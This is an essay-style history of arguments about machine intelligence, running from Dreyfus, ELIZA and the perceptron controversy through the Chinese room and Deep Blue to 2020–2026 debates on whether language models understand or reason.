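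Dreyfus argued that skill mostly does not come from following rules. A beginner at chess may count out moves one by one, but an experienced player first notices that part of the board looks promising or weak, and only then begins to count. Dreyfus thought this depended on a background awareness of the whole position, and that people rely on a similar background when they recognise a face or find the right thing to say in conversation. He drew on the philosophers Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty, who held that people cope with the world through their bodies and habits before they form any theory of it. He thought programmers left out what makes facts relevant when they wrote down explicit facts and rules. Adding rules about relevance would not help, because a program would also need a way to determine when to apply those rules.

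Turing had already considered part of this argument. He agreed that nobody could write rules of conduct for every situation, but distinguished these from laws of behaviour, which describe what a person's body does whether or not the person knows them. A chess player may be unable to state any rules she follows, yet her brain may still work in a way that a computer could reproduce. Dreyfus's argument was therefore strong against programs built from explicit rules, like those of Newell and Simon, but much weaker against computers in general. He made the same kind of mistake as Descartes, who judged all machines by the ones he could picture.

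Dreyfus also wrote that no chess program could yet play even amateur chess, and he enjoyed recalling that a ten-year-old had beaten one. In 1967 Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at MIT, arranged for him to play Mac Hack, a new program by Richard Greenblatt, and Dreyfus lost. A computing bulletin reported in a headline that a ten-year-old could beat the machine but the machine could beat Dreyfus. Dreyfus complained that he had never said a computer could not play chess.

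His remark was accurate, since it concerned the programs of 1965. But he had also argued that a program without a player's background awareness would be unable to handle the multiplying possibilities, and had suggested that progress was near its limit. Mac Hack was evidence against that. It beat an amateur by examining far more positions than a person does, using heuristics to choose which moves to follow up.

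The game gave no evidence about how Dreyfus chose his moves, so it neither supported nor weakened his account of human skill. It also did not support Newell and Simon's prediction. Their ten-year deadline passed soon afterwards, and no computer had become chess champion or proved an important new theorem.

### ELIZA

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT who made a point of having lunch with Dreyfus, had meanwhile written ELIZA, a program that people took for a good listener. He described it in 1966. Its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist who mostly turns a patient's remarks into questions.

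ELIZA searched each sentence for keywords, each of which had patterns attached. If someone typed "It seems that you hate me", the program found "you" followed later by "me", put the words between them into a stored frame, and replied, "What makes you think I hate you". It had no information about hatred and would have done the same with any other verb. If it found no keyword, it returned to something the person had said earlier or used an all-purpose phrase such as "Please go on".

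Weizenbaum had ELIZA play a therapist because a therapist can seem to know nothing without seeming stupid. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist says, "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the therapist has a reason for asking. People made the same assumption about ELIZA. Weizenbaum's secretary, who had watched him build it, asked him to leave the room while she typed to it. Some psychiatrists thought that programs like it might one day treat patients. Weizenbaum was alarmed that such a simple program could affect people this way after brief use.

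Weizenbaum wrote in 1966 that some people were hard to convince that ELIZA was not human, and called this a "striking form of Turing's test". But the people who confided in ELIZA were not trying to find out whether it was a machine, and they had no human respondent to compare it with. An interrogator who asked how many packs of pencils to buy might have got the reply "Why do you ask?" Like Clever Hans, ELIZA depended on what the people around it supplied, and it failed under the outcome definition as soon as someone needed an answer.

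Gonçalves goes further and argues that Turing's rules excluded programs like ELIZA. In 1951 Turing called it a "gross form of cheating" to arrange a machine's education so that it grew into a form planned in advance. He was less strict in 1950, when he suggested that a machine in the game would make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic to confuse the interrogator. He also chose average judges and gave them five minutes, which left his test open to the credulity that ELIZA revealed. In Turing and Braithwaite's *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* (1952), a BBC discussion with Jefferson and others, he repeated that the judges should not be experts on machines. He had written in 1948 that people stop seeing intelligence in a thing once they know the rules of its behaviour, so he had reason to expect that experts would be too reluctant to see it.

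Ten years after describing ELIZA, Weizenbaum published *Computer Power and Human Reason*, which separated calculation from judgement. A computer can calculate which option best meets a goal someone has given it. Judgement also involves deciding what matters, and Weizenbaum thought people learn to do this by living among others, being cared for and suffering losses. He reported that McCarthy had once asked what judges know that people cannot tell a computer, and he thought it obscene even to ask. He held that a computer should not sentence a defendant or treat a psychiatric patient, even if its decisions looked as good as a person's.

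McCarthy reviewed the book and called it moralistic and incoherent. He thought using a program as a therapist would be moral if it cured people, though he doubted that computer science could produce such a program. The two men were answering different questions. Weizenbaum's distinction combines a claim about what computers lack, which evidence might overturn, with a claim about which decisions people should keep for themselves, which no computer's performance could refute. A defendant might reasonably want a human judge for reasons unrelated to accuracy, such as having someone to hold responsible for the sentence. Those reasons would apply even to a computer that reasoned perfectly, so they cannot show that computers do not reason.

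### McDermott's warning

The AI researcher Drew McDermott made a different complaint in his 1976 article *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*. His colleagues liked to name parts of their programs after mental abilities. A programmer who calls a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND" has assumed what the program was supposed to show, and may mislead other people and, above all, himself. McDermott called such names "wishful mnemonics". He thought Newell and Simon's General Problem Solver should have had a name like "Local Feature-Guided Network Searcher", which would have caused less excitement.

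In 1976, Drew McDermott advised programmers who had named a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND" to call it something meaningless, such as "G0034", and then see whether they could convince anyone that G0034 did some part of understanding. This check is useful because people have to judge the program by what it does instead of by its name. It can also mislead, because a purely mechanical description makes almost anything look unintelligent, including a human brain. Turing had made a related point by comparing the mind to an onion. Each time people explain one of its operations mechanically, they peel it off as not belonging to the real mind, and they may reach the last skin and find nothing inside.

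McDermott knew that names also affected funding. The American government had cut its support for machine translation in the 1960s after the results fell short of expectations. He suggested that the researchers might still have been getting government money if they had called their work "word-by-word text manipulation".

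## Neural networks, chess and the AI effect, 1958–1997

While Newell and Simon were saying that programs that manipulate symbols could think, the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt was saying much the same about his perceptron, a simple network of artificial neurons that learned from examples. The US Office of Naval Research paid for it. When Rosenblatt demonstrated it in Washington in July 1958, the *New York Times* reported that the Navy expected a later version to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence".

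In the demonstration, a computer simulating a perceptron classified 100 squares by whether they were on the left or right of a field, and 97 of its answers were correct. Olazaran (1991), in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, points out that it had not learned what a square was. The perceptron judged shapes by how much they overlapped on its grid of sensors, so it treated a square and a triangle in the same place as similar, but not two squares in different places.

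Rosenblatt also did boundary-work against digital computers. He told *The New Yorker* that they lacked creativity because specialists had to prepare every problem for them, and he wrote in 1959 that the perceptron was the first machine "capable of having original ideas". He was distinguishing one machine from another by its capacity for origination, which Lovelace had used to distinguish people from machines. His main opponent was Marvin Minsky, a schoolmate from the Bronx who had worked on neural networks before turning to symbolic methods. They quarrelled at conferences for years.

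### What a perceptron can compute

Rosenblatt's first machine, the Mark 1, had 400 light sensors wired at random to 512 intermediate units, which fed eight output units. Small motors adjusted the strength, or weight, of the connections to the output units. An output unit multiplies each incoming signal by its weight, adds up the results and fires if the total reaches a threshold:

$$\text{output} = 1 \ \text{ if } \ \sum_i w_i v_i \ge \theta, \quad \text{otherwise } 0$$

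Here $v_i$ is a signal, $w_i$ its weight and $\theta$ the threshold. During training, a rule changes the weights whenever the output is wrong. If some set of weights can sort the examples correctly, the rule will find one in a finite number of steps.

For some tasks, no such weights exist. The simplest is exclusive-or, in which a unit with two inputs must fire when exactly one of them is on.

| First input | Second input | Required output | What this requires |
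|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | $0 < \theta$ |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | $w_1 \ge \theta$ |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | $w_2 \ge \theta$ |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | $w_1 + w_2 < \theta$ |

The two middle rows require each weight to be at least $\theta$, so the weights sum to at least $2\theta$. Since $\theta$ is positive, $2\theta$ is more than $\theta$, which contradicts the last row.

One extra unit between the inputs and the output, called a hidden unit, solves the problem. Suppose each input connects to the output unit with a weight of 1, and the output unit has a threshold of 0.5. The hidden unit fires only when both inputs are on, and its connection to the output unit has a weight of −2. The output unit then receives 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 and stays off.

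A real perceptron might already have an intermediate unit wired to compute exclusive-or, so Minsky and his MIT colleague Seymour Papert proved something more general in their book *Perceptrons* (1969). Exclusive-or tests whether an odd number of inputs is on, and they considered the same test for a whole grid of sensors. A perceptron with one layer of adjustable weights can perform this test only if at least one intermediate unit is connected to every sensor, which defeats the purpose of combining many small, local observations. Deciding whether a figure is all in one piece poses a similar difficulty. Ordinary computer programs do both tasks easily.

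David Block, a colleague of Rosenblatt's, replied that people are bad at these tasks too. Nobody can see whether a newspaper photograph has an odd number of dots. The cover of *Perceptrons* showed two patterns, one connected and one not, and it is almost impossible to tell by looking which is which. Block's demand for equal treatment was reasonable, because Rosenblatt was trying to model human perception. But a person can also count the dots or trace the pattern with a finger, which a perceptron could not do.

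### Why work on neural networks stopped

Minsky later said that there had been several thousand papers on perceptrons before 1969 and that his book had "put a stop to those". Olazaran, who interviewed many of the people involved, found that the work was in trouble well before 1969. A 1961 review used exclusive-or to illustrate the limits of single-layer networks, and Rosenblatt himself published a list of fifteen unsolved problems in 1962. By about 1966 the other two main groups, at Stanford University and the nearby Stanford Research Institute (SRI), had turned to other projects. The book's theorems did not cover networks with several layers of adjustable weights, about which Minsky and Papert offered only an "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile".

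Many people nevertheless took the book as proof that neural networks in general had failed. In *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (1996), Olazaran argues that this reading prevailed because the symbolic approach was becoming established and its proponents needed to justify its position. Papert partly agreed. He wrote in 1988 that there had been "some hostility in the energy behind the research" and that he and Minsky had wanted to stop neural networks from absorbing funds. He also complained that AI researchers had appropriated the book as proof that neural networks were "universally bad". He admitted in The Daily Papert's *One AI or Many?* that he was hardly neutral, since the usual history gives him a part in a fairy tale about two sister sciences, one natural and one artificial.

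Fleck (1982), in *Development and Establishment in Artificial Intelligence*, pointed out that a small group of laboratories dominated the field's money, computers and posts. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), most American government support for AI came from ARPA (later DARPA), the Defense Department's research agency. A former official at the Office of Naval Research told Olazaran that his office could offer a project $40,000 or $50,000, while ARPA could offer hundreds of thousands or even millions. Rosenblatt never obtained ARPA's support. When money for neural networks ran out at SRI, the group hired one of Minsky's students to teach them LISP, the programming language of symbolic AI, and proposed a robot to ARPA. Getting the money took them up to two years, partly because some of the people they had to persuade disliked perceptrons.

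The AI community grew steadily during the 1970s, according to *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* in Communications of the ACM, so a general decline in AI does not explain why neural networks lost support. In 1976 Newell and Simon counted the absence of competing hypotheses as evidence that intelligence consists of manipulating symbols. This evidence was weak because neural networks, the main competitor, had lost their funding.

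The best objection to Olazaran's argument comes from his own interviews. Researchers knew that hidden units could overcome the limits of a single layer, but not how to train them. When a network with hidden units gives a wrong answer, it is hard to tell which weights caused the error. Bernard Widrow, who led the Stanford University group, said that they "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded", and that this failure was the main reason he gave up. Researchers at SRI said they had failed too. Interest in neural networks revived soon after a training method called backpropagation became widely known in 1986. Backpropagation replaces each unit's sudden jump from 0 to 1 with a smooth curve, so that a researcher can calculate how a small change in any weight would affect the error.

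Olazaran holds that technical superiority cannot explain how a scientific controversy ends, because which side is superior is decided by the controversy itself. That may be true of the dispute over whether neural networks had a future, but both sides agreed that nobody could reliably train more than one layer. Even Widrow, who had no stake in symbolic AI, left to work on antennas and telephone lines, where his methods succeeded. The obstacle was therefore real, and it explains much of the decline before 1969. It does not explain why people treated theorems about one layer as if they settled the question for several, or why so few were paid to look for a training method afterwards. Olazaran's account of money and authority explains both better.

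### The Chinese room

Minsky and Rosenblatt disagreed about which kind of machine could be intelligent. In 1980 John Searle, a philosopher at Berkeley, argued that no machine could understand anything merely by running a program. He had in mind programs that answered questions about short stories. For example, if a story was about a man who was served a burnt hamburger and stormed out without paying, such a program could answer that he probably had not eaten it.

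Searle imagined himself locked in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass him Chinese characters, which he cannot read. The rules tell him which characters to pass back, based only on the characters' shapes. Unknown to him, the characters he receives form a story and questions about it, and his replies are as good as a native speaker's. Searle would be doing everything a computer does when it runs a program, yet he would not understand a word of Chinese. He concluded that running a program cannot be enough for understanding.

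Critics offered several replies:

- **The systems reply.** Searle is only one part of the system, and the whole system, including the rulebook, understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules and work outdoors, so that he was the whole system, and he would still not understand.
- **The robot reply.** A program could learn what words refer to if it controlled a robot with cameras and arms. Searle answered that the cameras would only send him more symbols that he could not read.
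- **The brain simulator reply.** A program could copy the firing of every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle imagined doing this with a network of water pipes and valves, and said that neither he nor the pipes would understand.
- **The other minds reply.** As Turing had argued against Jefferson, people have only behaviour to go on in judging other minds. Searle answered that he was asking what understanding is, and not how people detect it.

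The systems reply is stronger than Searle allowed. If he memorised the rules, he might be running a second set of thoughts that he could not report in English, and his own ignorance of Chinese would not rule out that something in him understood it. But the reply does not show that anything would understand Chinese. Both sides rely on intuitions about an enormous rulebook and a man who would take a very long time to answer a question.

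Searle separates the understanding definition completely from the outcome definition by assuming that the machine's answers are perfect. He could not have been changing his standard in response to a machine's success, since no program of 1980 could converse in Chinese. However, his position means that no later success in conversation could count against it. He thought that brains produce understanding through their biological powers, but he did not say which ones, so researchers could not check whether some other machine had them.

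### Chess before and after Deep Blue

Chess had been a test of machine intelligence since Turing's time. In 1958 Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote that anyone who devised a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". They allowed that someone might find a trick that was to human chess what the wheel is to the leg, though they saw no sign of one. A machine that used such a trick might play superbly without revealing anything about human thought.

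IBM's Deep Blue came close to being one. It looked ahead by trying its legal moves, the opponent's replies, its own answers to those and so on, and then scored the positions it reached. For one move and one reply, the value of a position is

$$V = \max_m \min_r S(m, r)$$

where $S(m, r)$ is the score after Deep Blue's move $m$ and the opponent's reply $r$. The formula assumes that the opponent will choose the reply that is worst for Deep Blue, and picks the move that leaves it best off even so. The machine also used a shortcut called alpha-beta search. Once it found one reply that ruined a move, it did not need to examine the others. Chess Programming Wiki's *Herbert Simon* names Newell and Simon among several people who invented this method independently.

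Deep Blue had 480 custom chips and could examine about 200 million positions a second. It scored positions on thousands of features, such as the safety of the king, which its engineers had chosen and adjusted with help from grandmasters. It also used stored openings and endgames. In May 1997 it beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½. He had won their first match, in 1996, by 4 to 2.

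The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted in 1979 that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have general intelligence, and might say it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. In 1996, after Deep Blue won a single game against Kasparov, he told the *New York Times* that he used to think chess required thought and now realised it didn't. He said that Kasparov was still a deep thinker, but that a machine could bypass deep thinking, just as one can fly without flapping wings. The next year Drew McDermott, who had mocked his colleagues' wishful mnemonics, used the same comparison to argue the opposite. He wrote that saying Deep Blue doesn't really think about chess is like saying an aeroplane doesn't really fly because it doesn't flap its wings.

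Searle adapted his Chinese room argument to chess. A man who had never heard of the game could follow a rulebook and pass out symbols that happened to stand for winning moves, so in Searle's view Deep Blue was not even playing chess. McCarthy objected on scientific grounds. Researchers had called chess the fruit fly of AI, a simple case for studying something general, but he thought they had behaved like geneticists who spent their time breeding fruit flies to race. IBM itself told the public that Deep Blue did not use artificial intelligence. Because IBM sold computers, it may have been happy to credit the victory to computing power.

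### Two readings of the AI effect

Many people in AI saw a pattern in this. Pamela McCorduck, who wrote a history of the field, observed that whenever someone got a computer to do something clever, critics said it wasn't thinking. She also noted that other fields absorbed AI's successes, leaving AI researchers with the unsolved problems. The roboticist Rodney Brooks said in 2002 that each time researchers work out a piece of intelligence, people say it is "just a computation".

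The best-known version is Tesler's theorem, usually quoted as "Artificial Intelligence is whatever hasn't been done yet". In his online *CV*, the computer scientist Larry Tesler says that his actual words, from about 1970, were "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet". The misquotation changes the subject from what people mean by intelligence to how a research field gets its name. Brooks's remark differs from both versions because in it people change their judgment when the machine's workings are explained. Turing had expected something similar when he compared the mind to an onion.

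Tesler explained the effect by people's wish to be special. He wrote that many people define humanity partly by its supposedly unique intelligence, so they have to exclude from intelligence whatever a machine or an animal can do. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* attributes a similar argument to Hofstadter, that people downgrade a task to a mechanical ability to preserve their distinction.

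On the other reading, people reasonably concluded from Deep Blue that chess skill was a poor sign of general ability in a machine. They had taken it as a good sign because humans who play chess well can also plan, talk and learn other games. Deep Blue played better than any of them but could do nothing else.

The timing of the objections to Deep Blue favours this second reading. Newell, Shaw and Simon had described the possible exception 39 years before the match, and Dreyfus had argued in 1965 that searching through moves was unlike human skill. Hofstadter did change his mind after seeing a machine succeed, but he had made a definite prediction and gave it up when the evidence went against it. Someone determined to defend human uniqueness could have avoided making such a prediction.

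Besides wanting to keep machines out, the critics objected that Deep Blue's methods would not carry over to other tasks. McCarthy remarked that chess programs depend on the limited number of moves worth considering. People could check this claim against Go, which offers far more moves at each turn. The program that beat the best Go players almost two decades later also searched ahead, but it relied on neural networks to judge positions and suggest moves.

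The critics have a harder time judging Kasparov and Deep Blue by the same standard. Kasparov also calculated variations and remembered openings. If calculation isn't thought, part of what he did at the board wasn't thought either. People also usually agree that a grandmaster is thinking about his next move without requiring him to be good at anything else. Deep Blue's win is therefore evidence that a machine can win at chess without general intelligence, but not that Deep Blue wasn't reasoning about chess. That further claim depends on defining reasoning by process or understanding, and anyone who defends such a definition would have to apply it to Kasparov too.

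### Evidence beyond anecdotes

People repeat the stories about the AI effect that fit it, a weakness Thorndike also saw in stories about clever dogs. Those who tell them also tend to treat critics as a single person who keeps changing his mind. The people who said in 1958 that chess was central to intelligence were mostly not the people who dismissed it in 1997. Hofstadter is a useful case because he is on record before and after computers became strong at chess.

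In *The AI Effect* (2023), the psychologists Santoro and Monin reported four experiments with nearly 5,000 people. Some participants read an article about advances in AI, while others read about something else, such as trees, or read nothing. All then rated how essential various traits are to being human. Those who had read about AI gave higher ratings to traits that people think AI lacks, such as humour, beliefs and personality, but did not give lower ratings to traits that AI shares, such as logic, memory and language.

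This is good evidence that thinking about machines changes how people describe humans, and it fits Gieryn's point that people choose different properties to distinguish themselves from different rivals. It only partly supports Tesler, whose theorem implies that abilities lose their standing once a machine has them, but Stanford's business school notes that cognitive skills still command high status and pay. The participants were also answering questions about being human, not about intelligence, and may simply have named what distinguishes people from the machines they had just read about, without feeling any need to defend themselves.

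Other experiments bear less directly on the two readings. The economist Rafael Lalive and his colleagues had people rate creative texts by humans and by ChatGPT. The raters could not easily tell the two apart, but they gave lower scores to the texts they believed were ChatGPT's. They may have been prejudiced against machines, or they may have guessed that the texts they disliked came from a machine. *Human Learning about AI Performance* (2024) paid participants for accurately predicting which tasks an AI system would get right, and found that they relied heavily on how hard the tasks seemed for humans. The same assumption made chess look like a sign of general intelligence. If the second reading is right, people should rely on it less as they see more machines do hard things and fail at easy ones.

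## What people mean when they say language models reason, 2020–2026

The dispute about language models was first about understanding and later about reasoning. In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) objected that researchers were describing models as "understanding" language when the models had only ever processed text. They asked readers to imagine two English speakers, A and B, typing messages to each other through an underwater cable between separate desert islands. An octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and cannot see the islands, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns, and in time it learns to predict B's replies. Then it cuts the cable and answers A itself.

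In Bender and Koller's 2020 thought experiment, an octopus intercepts the messages between two people, A and B, learns their patterns, and then replies to A in B's place. The octopus has little trouble with small talk. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, it can reply "Cool idea, great job!" because B used to say that in answer to similar messages. Then a bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon from them. Bender and Koller thought the octopus would fail here because it has never connected the word "stick" with any object.

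They defined meaning as a relation

$$M \subseteq E \times I$$

where $E$ is the set of expressions and $I$ the set of intents that people use them to convey, such as getting someone to open a window. To understand an expression is to work out the intent behind it. Text contains expressions but not intents, so Bender and Koller argued that a system with nothing but text cannot learn how the two are related.

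This is an understanding definition similar to Searle's. But Searle assumed that his Chinese room gave perfect answers, whereas Bender and Koller predicted that a system trained only on text would fail a sensitive enough test, so evidence could count against their view. They tried the bear problem on GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, and it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!"

Later models did much better with questions about physical things. In *Language and Thought*, Rothschild (2025) describes asking ChatGPT what would happen to a roll of toilet paper on a table with one short leg. It answered that gravity would move the roll towards the lower side. This counts against the prediction but does not refute it, because the models behind ChatGPT were by then trained on images as well as text.

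A more important change is that developers now often train a model by running the code it writes and rewarding it when the code works. Bender and Koller considered a model that learns from computer programs without ever seeing what they do, and they took a program's meaning to be the way it turns inputs into outputs. Running the code supplies some of the information they said was missing. Their argument still applies to a system that learns from text alone, but companies no longer make their best models that way.

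In 2021 Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues gave this view its best-known name when they called language models "stochastic parrots". Kempt and Lavie explain in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!* (2026) that the phrase describes a system that strings probable words together without understanding them, much as a parrot repeats and recombines sounds. Descartes had used real parrots to make a similar point. But he expected that anything without understanding would be unable to hold a conversation, an assumption that critics of chatbots could no longer rely on.

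### What researchers believed

Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, asked people who work on natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computing that deals with human language, whether they agreed that a model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language "in some non-trivial sense". According to *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (2022), 51 per cent agreed and 49 per cent disagreed.

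The question was about what some future model could do, not about the models of 2022, and respondents decided for themselves which senses of "understand" were trivial. Two people could therefore agree about every model and still give opposite answers. Michael and colleagues reported results for only 327 active researchers, about 5 per cent of those who qualified, and 58 per cent of these respondents were in the United States.

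A newer survey, *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2025), collected 303 complete responses between November 2024 and January 2025 from researchers in language processing, neuroscience and other fields. Only 29 per cent of respondents regarded current systems as intelligent. While 83 per cent considered reasoning, defined in the survey as logical inference, relevant to intelligence, 59 per cent said current models lacked it. They chose reasoning as lacking more often than any of the other nine criteria.

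The two surveys asked different questions of different people, so these figures do not show that opinion had turned against the models since 2022. The newer survey closed only months after the first reasoning model came out, so it is weak evidence of what researchers think in 2026.

Many participants in the newer survey gave up when they reached the questions about intelligence, and Højer and colleagues suspect that even interested researchers find it hard to say what they mean by the word. The 16 per cent whose research goal was to build intelligent systems were more likely than the others to think such systems already existed. Gieryn would have expected this, although people impressed by the systems may simply be more inclined to build them.

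### How "reasoning" became a technical label

In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues introduced chain-of-thought prompting, which uses worked examples to get a model to write out intermediate steps before its answer. They wrote that this "does not answer whether the neural network is actually 'reasoning'", and left the question open. Yet their title, *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, implies that the models could already reason.

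Others soon dropped the caution too. A paper from the same year was titled *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, where "zero-shot" means the prompt contains no worked examples. In *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, Bertram Højer, who also led the newer survey, traces the word "reasoning" through the field's influential papers and concludes that it came to describe the format of a model's output. Researchers said a model reasoned if it wrote steps before its answer.

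Companies then trained models to write such steps without special prompts. Kempt and Lavie describe the usual stages. Developers first train a model on detailed human-written solutions, which teaches it the form of a worked answer. They then have it produce its own solutions and reward the good ones. People may rank the solutions, and a second model learns to predict their rankings. In mathematics and programming, a program can check the answer instead.

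Whether language models reason was an open question in 2022, but companies later used the language of thinking to name and describe their products. OpenAI told customers that its o1 models "think before they answer". Alibaba, a Chinese company, gave some of its Qwen models a setting called "enable_thinking", which makes them write longer intermediate text.

### Two meanings at once

LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) argue in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* that the AI industry profits from words that have both a narrow technical sense and a rich everyday one. "Reasoning", in the technical sense, means writing text before an answer. A company can advertise a reasoning model, benefit when buyers think of the everyday sense, and tell critics that it only meant the technical one. LaCroix and colleagues call this "glosslighting", from "glossary" and "gaslight", and also find it in "hallucination",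 "agent" and "alignment".

These critics say the confusion helps researchers publish, companies raise money and journalists write headlines, whereas others complain that communities misunderstand each other by accident. Even when the confusion isn't deliberate, these critics hold people responsible for using a word if they can foresee that the public will misread it, and they don't accept scare quotes or footnotes as an excuse. Like McDermott in 1976, they recommend colourless technical names.

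The new word has the fault it describes, because "gaslight" makes most people think of deliberate cruelty, while LaCroix and colleagues explain in a footnote that gaslighting need not be intentional. They could reply that they write for academics, who read footnotes, but AI researchers could say the same about the papers of 2022. For "reasoning", their evidence is the wording of papers and products. Their charge depends on what buyers believe when they read the label, which they do not measure.

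The best defence of the label "reasoning" is that sciences often take an everyday word and narrow its meaning. Physicists, for example, say that someone holding a heavy suitcase motionless does no work on it, and nobody considers this dishonest. LaCroix and colleagues accept that this practice is normal, and they cite the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's advice that the new concept should be similar to the old one, exact, fruitful and simple.

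"Reasoning model" meets Carnap's standard fairly well. The term marks a real difference in how developers train models, and William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal have proved that writing intermediate steps enlarges the class of problems that transformers, the networks behind most language models, can solve. The resemblance to everyday reasoning is harder to defend because it depends partly on whether the written steps help produce the answer, which experimenters have had to test. These points therefore justify using the label to tell one kind of model from another, but they don't justify a company telling a hospital that a model will think through a case as a doctor would.

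Højer proposes replacing "reasoning" with "inference", which in machine learning means roughly the same as prediction. He found that the field's definitions of reasoning did not settle what the word meant. One survey of research, for example, defined it as thinking "in a logical and systematic way" but then allowed an informal kind that relies on intuition and common sense. "Inference" would still have a double meaning, since in logic an inference is a step of reasoning, and Højer's own survey had defined reasoning as "logical inference".

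### Højer's argument from probability

Højer also argues that language models do not fit the standard definitions. A model takes a stretch of text $x$ and gives a probability to each word or part of a word that might come next, which he writes as $\kappa(\cdot \mid x)$. Suppose someone changes $x$ in a way that makes no logical difference, for example by turning the pencils in the shop problem into pens. Call the new text $t(x)$. A logical system should then give almost the same probabilities as before:

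$$V\big(\kappa(\cdot \mid x),\ \kappa(\cdot \mid t(x))\big) \le \epsilon$$

Here $V$ measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are, and $\epsilon$ is a small allowance for error. Nothing in a model's design or training guarantees this condition, and models often violate it. Højer concludes that their apparent logic consists of regularities learned from data.

The inequality usefully expresses what a perturbation test measures, but it does not support so strong a conclusion. Højer cites the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who showed that people choose differently when the same options are worded differently. By this standard, people would not reason either. Højer also stresses that a model is a Markov process, meaning that its next step depends only on its present state, but this is true of any computer with a fixed memory, including one running a theorem prover.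 And he treats training as a search for the most likely next word, although developers of reasoning models also reward correct answers, however unlikely the wording.

### Simulated reasoning

Kempt and Lavie think the parrot metaphor suited early language models but no longer fits. A reasoning model can use what it has just written to find a mistake and try another approach, which parrots cannot do. Kempt and Lavie also worry that people who think of a model as a parrot will underestimate the risks of using it and see less need to regulate it.

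Some people define reasoning as the ability to solve problems or produce new information through one's own intellectual capacity, and say that it can be "purely behavioral". By this definition, a model is reasoning if it makes progress on a problem by imitating the steps of someone thinking it through, even if it does not understand those steps. Children also learn to reason partly by copying others, and adults use methods they could not justify.

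Whether a simulation counts as the real thing depends on what it simulates. A simulated storm produces no rain, but a simulated addition gives the real sum. Kempt and Lavie make a good case that solving problems is more like addition. Their phrase about one's own intellectual capacity is a difficulty, because it presumably excludes a pupil who copies a neighbour's work. They therefore need a way to tell when a model is copying, and its behaviour alone may not show this. They also grant that models lack common sense and can go wrong in ways that people do not, so anyone who accepts their definition still has to ask how far to trust a particular answer.

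Rothschild gives a more modest definition based on outcomes. A system is a general reasoner if it regularly makes reasonably good inferences in many of the fields people reason about, and does so by more than memory. He thinks language models meet this standard and that language itself explains why. *War and Peace* takes up about as much storage as half a minute of poor-quality video, because words leave out nearly everything except what people care about. A system that works with words therefore has much less to predict than one that works with video.

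### Intelligence in human discourse

In *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, Collins and Thorne (2026) also give language a central place, but they credit the people who wrote it. Harry Collins, a sociologist who spent decades among gravitational-wave physicists, holds that knowledge belongs to groups. He once sent some of these physicists a professional-looking paper that attacked their methods. They decided to ignore it because they had never heard of the author or the journal, and its style seemed wrong. Experts learn to make such judgements mostly by talking to one another, and models have no access to those conversations.

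In this view, models seem to grow cleverer because people write down more of what they know. Collins and Thorne's main example is the Monty Hall problem. A contestant picks one of three doors, knowing that one hides a car and the other two hide goats. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to reveal a goat and lets the contestant switch. The first choice has a one-in-three chance of being right, so switching wins two times out of three.

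In 2023 Colin Fraser gave ChatGPT a version of the Monty Hall problem in which the doors were made of glass. ChatGPT still advised switching, although the contestant could see the car. Later versions answered correctly. Collins and Thorne suspect this was because people had discussed Fraser's puzzle online or developers had corrected the answer by hand.

To test this, Collins and Thorne wrote a version of the Monty Hall problem that nobody had discussed, in which the players are survivors of an apocalypse. A contestant chooses box A, and the host opens box C and reveals a goat. In April 2025, Collins and Thorne asked 20 models whether the contestant should switch boxes. All 20 answered yes, including reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3. Claude wrote that the mathematics stays the same even when resources are scarce. But all ten people whose answers were counted considered that, after an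 apocalypse, a goat might be worth more than a car. A contestant who wants the goat should keep box A, which contains a goat two times out of three.

Every model missed this, which is striking, but the comparison with people was loose. Collins and Thorne received 14 human replies and excluded four, two because they gave no reasons and two because they disputed the standard solution. They had explained the original puzzle and its answer to the human participants beforehand, which may have made the apocalypse stand out as the only new element. Some of the remaining ten still got the odds wrong. The experiment also did not distinguish a model that lacks information about what a goat is worth to a starving person from one that has this information but treats the car as the prize anyone playing "the Monty Hall game" wants.

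Collins and Thorne expected models to answer the puzzle correctly within a year or two of publication, because by then people would have written about it. This makes their theory hard to test, because it can explain both failure and success. A better test would be to give each generation of models new puzzles and see whether failures become rarer. One of Collins's own trials counts against the theory. He kept the doors opaque but had the goats defecate on their way into the boxes, leaving a trail, and ChatGPT handled this perfectly, a success that Collins and Thorne call a puzzle.

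They also claim that models fail as soon as people ask kinds of questions that nobody has written about. The geometry result of May 2026 is hard to reconcile with this, because there was no existing solution for the model to read. They allow that computers may contribute to what they call hypernormal sciences, in which experts agree so completely on methods that progress means solving set puzzles. Mathematics may be one of these. If so, their claim no longer covers some of the hardest reasoning that people do.

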